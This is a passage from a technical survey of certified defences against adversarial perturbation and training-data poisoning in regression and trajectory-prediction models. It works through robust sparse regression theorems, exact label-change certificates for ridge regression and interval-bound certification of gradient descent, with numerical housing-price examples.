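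Reading both as "90% safe" would misinterpret at least one of them, but the difference probably has little effect on the ranking. Raising the required probability for α-smoothing to 99.9% would reduce its best radii on the digits by only about 0.006, and the full certificate's mean radius barely changed between 90% and 95% confidence.

### Smoothing without a certificate in traffic prediction

A developer may also average noisy predictions to reduce errors under attack, without certifying anything. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this on Trajectron++ and ADAPT, two models that predict where another vehicle will drive. They used L-GAP, a dataset from a driving simulator in which a car turns left across oncoming traffic, and rounD, a dataset of recordings of German roundabouts.

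The attacker drives the other vehicle and slightly alters its past movements to mislead the model. The attack changes control inputs, such as acceleration, so the altered path remains physically possible. It uses the model's gradients to increase the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. The alteration is limited to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

To smooth a prediction, the researchers averaged 20 outputs, adding noise either to the recorded positions or to the control inputs. They found one setting for each model that reduced the error under every attack on both datasets without retraining. For Trajectron++ it was noise on the positions, and for ADAPT noise on the controls, both at the lowest level of 0.25 metres. The average errors in metres were:

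| Model and dataset | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 0.5 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | No | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| | Yes | 0.471 | 0.637 | 0.833 | 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | No | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| | Yes | 0.341 | 1.405 | 1.610 | 2.708 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | No | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| | Yes | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.558 | 1.428 |
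| ADAPT, rounD | No | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |
| | Yes | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.552 | 0.569 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack by between about 1% and 72%. Without an attack, it nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error on roundabouts but slightly reduced ADAPT's. Training Trajectron++ with noise on the controls and then smoothing in the same way lowered its error on roundabouts under the 1-metre attack to 1.104 metres.

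Other settings made errors much larger. With 1 metre of noise on the controls and no retraining, the error of Trajectron++ under the weakest roundabout attack rose from 4.989 to 10.604 metres. With 1 metre of noise on the positions, ADAPT's error on unaltered L-GAP data rose from 1.169 to 6.576 metres. The best settings came from the same experiments that measured the improvement, so a developer with another model would have to test several settings.

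All of these figures are average errors under particular attacks, and the paper describes no attack designed to defeat the smoothing. Schumann and colleagues leave certification to future work, including whether α-smoothing's guarantees would be tight enough to be useful for driving. They also call their work the first use of smoothing in trajectory prediction, but Bahari and colleagues had already certified predictions of pedestrians' paths in 2024.

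## Poisoning certificates that assume linear data or a particular learner

Randomized smoothing certifies any model it is given, even one trained on poisoned data, so a certificate against poisoning must also cover training. Some defences assume that the genuine data follow a linear model, whose coefficients the learner can recover despite the attack. Others assume nothing about how the data were generated, but their proofs apply only to one kind of training procedure.

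### From coefficients to one prediction

Suppose genuine prices equal w*·x plus random noise, where w* holds the true coefficients. A defence returns ŵ after the attack, with a proof that ŵ − w* has ℓ2 length at most D. For any input x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|ŵ·x − w*·x| = |(ŵ − w*)·x| ≤ D‖x‖₂

We can treat the constant b as the coefficient of an extra feature that always equals 1. Our house is then (0.6, 0.4, 1), which has length 1.23. If D is 0.1, the prediction is within $12,300 of the price that the true law gives. The bound holds for every input at once, even one the attacker chooses, so a theorem about coefficients yields a pointwise guarantee. The actual sale price can be further from the prediction because of the noise.

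The inequality holds for any two linear functions, but w*·x is the expected price of the house only if the data are linear. The proofs that limit D also rely on linear data, because linearity makes all the genuine sales consistent with the same coefficients, whichever sales the attacker leaves in place.

### Sparse laws with independent features

Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, study a linear law with d features, only s of which have non-zero coefficients. The attacker adds up to ηn false examples, with any features and prices, to n genuine ones. A single false example can make lasso and a broad class of other convex methods select the wrong features.

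The defence assumes that the features are independent. If each also has mean zero and variance one, the average product of a feature and the price equals that feature's coefficient. For each feature, the procedure computes this product on every example, drops the ηn largest in absolute value and averages the rest. It keeps the s features with the largest averages and sets all other coefficients to zero. A false product can remain in the average only if the procedure has dropped a genuine one at least as large, which limits the damage.

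The theorem also requires the features and the noise to be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. With probability at least 1 − 1/d², the coefficient error is then at most a constant times

√(‖w*‖² + τ²) · (√(s log d / n) + η√s log d)

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise in the prices. The first factor is the standard deviation of the prices themselves. More data shrink the first term in the second bracket but not the other term, which comes from the attack. In the paper's simulations d is 4,000 and s is 10, so 1% of false examples would contribute 0.26 standard deviations of price, before the constant.

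Converting this into a bound on one prediction loosens it, because we have to multiply by the length of the input x. With 4,000 features of unit variance, that length is typically about 63. Sparsity reduces the multiplier, because ŵ and w* differ in at most 2s = 20 places and we need to count only the 20 largest entries of x in absolute value. For Gaussian features, these typically have a combined length of about 14.

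A more obvious defence would search every set of n examples and s features for the best fit. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor prove that in one Gaussian setting an attacker can defeat even a perfect search once η reaches about 3/(s + 1). Their procedure tolerates an η proportional to 1/(√s log d), which falls more slowly as s grows. But ignoring constants, this limit is higher only when √s exceeds log d, which for 4,000 features requires at least 69 non-zero coefficients.

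### Gaussian features

In *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2018) allow a fixed share η of the examples to be corrupted, regardless of how many coefficients are non-zero, but they assume that the features and noise are Gaussian.

Liu, Shen and colleagues' method starts with every coefficient at zero, repeatedly moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the squared error, and keeps only the largest ones after each step. Ordinary gradient descent averages this direction over all examples, so one false example can change the average by any amount. Their method uses a robust estimate of the average instead. One version gives less weight to examples that make the gradients vary more than they would under the assumed Gaussian distribution.

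If the features are independent with equal variances, the coefficient error is of order τη, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. If each feature may be correlated with a few unknown others, a second version achieves an error of order τ√η. Both versions recover the coefficients exactly when the prices contain no noise. The τη rate requires on the order of s² log d/η² examples, which is about 8 million for 10 non-zero coefficients, 4,000 features and 1% corruption, ignoring constant factors.

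*Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) relaxes the distributional assumptions further. It allows most of the noise to be extreme, as long as the noise is independent of the features and a small share of it is moderate in size. Under conditions on the fourth and eighth moments of the features, one of its algorithms improves on the √η rate. The paper still assumes that the underlying relationship is linear.

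### Low-rank features

The 2013 result assumes that features are independent. In *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (later published as *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*), Liu, Li and colleagues (2016) object that real features rarely are. For example, larger houses have more rooms. Liu, Li and colleagues also object that the result makes each feature's variance shrink as 1/n, but that is only a choice of units.

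They assume instead that the genuine features are approximately *low-rank*, meaning that a few underlying quantities determine nearly all of them. Their method first looks for the subspace that contains the genuine inputs, then runs a trimmed regression within it.

When the features contain no noise, let M be the largest number of genuine examples that fit into a subspace with one dimension fewer than the right one. Recovering the right subspace is possible exactly when M plus the number of false examples is below n, the number of genuine examples. Otherwise, the attacker has enough false examples to imitate the right subspace. In the seaside town example, 900 of the 1,000 genuine sales are outside the town and have a town feature of zero, so M is at least 900, and an attacker with 100 false sales can defeat every algorithm at least half the time. With noisy features, the corresponding condition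 compares two quantities that depend on the clean data, which the user doesn't have.

The error theorem bounds an average. With high probability, the expected squared difference between the model's predictions and those of the true law is at most a logarithmic factor times

4τ²(1 + √(1/(1 − η)))²

At η = 0.2 this is about 18τ². Hammoudeh and Lowd list the result among pointwise guarantees, but it gives no limit for any particular house.

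Liu, Li and colleagues add that when the prices contain no noise, the attacker can do nothing as long as false examples are a minority. The successful attack on TRIM in the seaside town is a counterexample. If all genuine prices follow the law exactly, the 900 sales elsewhere and 100 of the false ones fit a linear model as perfectly as the 1,000 genuine sales, so trimming can't distinguish the two sets. The claim is true if the condition on M also holds, because any genuine sales left after trimming are then enough to determine the coefficients.

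All three theorems leave their constants unspecified, so a developer can't use them to calculate a limit in dollars.

### A curved relationship

Suppose houses come in three equally common sizes, with prices that rise faster as the houses get larger. The least-squares line through these prices is 1.9 + 2x, in units of $100,000:

| Floor area x | True price | Price on the best line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
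| 0 | $200,000 | $190,000 | −$10,000 |
| 0.5 | $270,000 | $290,000 | +$20,000 |
| 1 | $400,000 | $390,000 | −$10,000 |

The coefficients (1.9, 2) are well defined, and a learner with enough clean data would find them. Suppose a defence keeps the coefficient error below 0.05 under attack. With the constant included, the medium house is the vector (1, 0.5), which has length 1.12, so the formula gives an error bound of $5,600. The prediction is actually at least $14,400 too high, and it would be $20,000 too high even with no attack and a coefficient error of zero.

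The bound fails because it measures the distance to the line, and the true price isn't on the line. If a user knew that no price was more than $20,000 from the line, adding $20,000 to the bound would make it valid again. But that would be a further assumption about the data, and it might not hold for unusual houses. If the same curve continues to x = 2, a house of that size is worth $840,000 and the line gives $590,000.

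Curvature also makes w* depend on the mix of houses. If an attacker deletes all sales of large houses, the best line becomes 2 + 1.4x and underprices large houses by $60,000. If the true relationship were exactly linear, deleting those sales would not change the best line.

Klivans and colleagues' bound on average error allows for this kind of misfit because it includes the error of the best linear function. For a single prediction, the user could add x² as a feature, since these prices equal 2 + 0.8x + 1.2x², which is linear in x and x². But x and x² aren't independent and can't both be Gaussian, so the theorems for sparse laws no longer apply as stated.

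### Whether the training data can confirm the assumption

A user could plot the errors against floor area and see the curve if the data were clean, but poisoning can remove the curve from the plot entirely. Suppose the training set contains 100 small houses, 100 large ones and only ten medium ones, priced as in the table. If an attacker changes the ten medium prices, less than 5% of the data, to $300,000, all 210 sales lie exactly on the line 2 + 2x. A learner would then overprice medium houses by $30,000.

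The same 210 records could come from a market where prices really are linear and nobody has altered anything. No test on the training set can distinguish the two cases. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor remark that the data alone can never reveal the corrupted share either. Their theorem needs only an upper limit on that share, but the limit has to come from outside knowledge.

A few verified sales of medium houses near $270,000, taken from a separate source, would reveal the curve, but a trusted sample can't establish linearity for kinds of house it doesn't contain. Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that when such an assumption fails, "any guarantee is no guarantee at all". That is true of the bound on a single prediction, and it is a reason to prefer assumptions about the learner, which its owner can check by reading the code.

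### Exact certificates for changed labels

*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) certifies predictions against changes to the training labels. These changes can represent attacks or biased records, such as salaries that reflect a gender pay gap. The paper's theorem covers ordinary least squares, and the same argument works for ridge regression, which the experiments use.

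Let X be the matrix of training features, with one row per sale, and y the list of prices. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖w‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The prediction for a new house x is therefore

f(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

The numbers zᵢ depend on the features and λ but not on the labels, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. Changing label i by some amount moves the prediction by zᵢ times that amount, whatever happens to the other labels. To find the worst change to k labels, the user calculates the largest effect each label can have and adds up the k largest effects.

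Take three sales with one feature, floor area measured from a reference size, and prices measured from $300,000. The floor areas are −1, 1 and 2, and λ is 4. The squared areas add up to 6, so for a new house with area 2 each weight is 2xᵢ/(6 + 4):

| Sale | Floor area | Price | Weight zᵢ | Largest change to the price | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | $250,000 | −0.2 | ±$20,000 | $4,000 |
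| 2 | 1 | $340,000 | 0.2 | ±$60,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $400,000 | 0.4 | ±$25,000 | $10,000 |

The weighted sum is 10 + 8 + 40 = 58 in thousands of dollars, so the model predicts $358,000. One changed label can move this by at most $12,000, two by $22,000 and three by $26,000. With a tolerance of $20,000, the certified count is 1. The certificate is exact, because an attacker who raises the prices of sales 2 and 3 by the full amounts moves the prediction by $22,000. Sale 3 has the largest weight, but sale 2 can move the prediction the most because its price can change more.

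Without the penalty, the divisor would be 6 instead of 10, and every effect would be two-thirds larger. A larger λ therefore makes predictions more stable but somewhat less accurate.

Meyer and colleagues tested the method on income data from Wisconsin with about 26,000 training records. With a tolerance of $2,000, the shares of test predictions that they could certify were:

| Largest change to a label | 1% of labels changed | 2% | 5% | 10% |
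|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±$1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| ±$2,000 | 100% | 96.6% | 84.1% | 35.2% |
| ±$4,000 | 91.2% | 84.2% | 14.2% | 0% |
| ±$10,000 | 69.6% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows that some people's predictions are unusually sensitive. When 10% of labels can change, 2.9% of predictions fail, even though no label changes by more than half the tolerance. For each of these predictions, the absolute values of the weights on the most influential 10% of labels must add up to more than 2. In a related classification task, Meyer and colleagues found a large gap in robustness between White and Black people in states with few Black residents.

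These certificates measure deviation from the model's own prediction, so they don't assume the data is linear. On the curved prices, a certificate would correctly state how far changed labels could move the $290,000 estimate, even though that estimate is $20,000 too high.

These certificates need the features to be genuine and the set of examples to be fixed, because inserting or deleting a sale changes every weight. The owner must also choose λ without using the labels. If cross-validation on possibly altered prices selects λ, the weights depend on the prices and the proof no longer applies. The proof doesn't cover lasso either, because lasso's predictions aren't a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights.

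Meyer and colleagues also give a faster version that doesn't require knowing the new house in advance. It finds the lowest and highest value that k label changes could give each coefficient, then uses interval arithmetic to bound any prediction. Certifying 10,000 predictions in the classification task took 22 seconds instead of 442. The intervals are wider than necessary, because the label changes that raise one coefficient most may not be the ones that raise another most.

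### Bounding every model that training could produce

A neural network has no formula for its trained parameters, but its training consists of many small steps that a program can bound one at a time. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this for *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly takes a batch of examples, averages the gradients of their errors, and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter:

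1. Set both limits to the parameter's initial value, which the attacker can't change.
2. For each example in the batch, bound the gradient over all parameter values within the current limits. Do this once for the example as received and once for every permitted alteration of it.
3. For each parameter, assume that the attacker altered the n examples with the most harmful effect on the average gradient, where n is now the number of altered examples allowed per batch.
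4. Subtract the largest possible step from the lower limit and the smallest from the upper limit, then go to the next batch.

The final limits on the parameters contain every model the attacker could have caused. Interval bound propagation or a version of CROWN then bounds the output for a particular input over all these models, which certifies that one prediction. If the attacker can insert examples with arbitrary values, training must also clip each example's gradient, because otherwise one example could move the parameters by any amount.

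A model whose only parameter is θ, the price it predicts for every house, shows how the limits grow. Suppose each batch contains the same two sales, at $200,000 and $400,000, and the attacker can change one price by up to $100,000. In units of $100,000, the average price is then between 2.5 and 3.5. The gradient of half the squared error is θ minus the average price, and each step subtracts half the gradient from θ. If θ starts at zero, it is between 1.25 and 1.75 after one step, and the computed limits are exact.

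At the second step, the new θ is halfway between the old θ and the average price, so the true range is 1.875 to 2.625. The method gives 1.625 to 2.875 because, like interval bound propagation, it treats linked quantities as unrelated. It computes the upper limit by starting from the highest θ and subtracting a gradient that is only possible at the lowest θ. After ten steps, the true range is just under $100,000 wide, while the computed range is about $5.7 million wide.

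Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds are also looser when the model has many parameters, because the method may assume that different examples are poisoned for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set.

In the first of two regression tests, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons modeled household electricity consumption. The bounds on its test error widened as the attacker altered more examples or made larger changes, and also as the network became wider or deeper. Larger batches narrowed the bounds because the same number of altered examples then had less influence on each training step.

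For the second task, they took a network that predicts steering angles from camera images and retrained only its final layers on a video with difficult lighting, assuming that some of the new labels might be false. The limits again widened as more labels were altered, and how quickly they widened depended strongly on how much each label could change. This certificate assumes that the earlier training data is clean.

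In both tasks, the reported certificate is an upper bound on mean squared error, so it is a guarantee on average error, although the same parameter bounds can also certify individual predictions. Changing a label did less damage than an equally large change to the features, because labels are used only to calculate the gradient, while features also affect the network's output.

The method leaves training unchanged, apart from any clipping, and typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but its certificates are weaker than those of ensembles. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their method did better than an ensemble of 3,000 models trained on separate parts of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapt such ensembles to regression by taking the median of the models' predictions, which requires neither linear data nor a particular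 learner. An altered example can affect only the model trained on its part of the data, so the median stays within the user's limits as long as more than half of the predictions do.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats poisoning in the same framework as *unlearning*, which removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, and *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. All three depend on how far the trained parameters can move when a few examples change.
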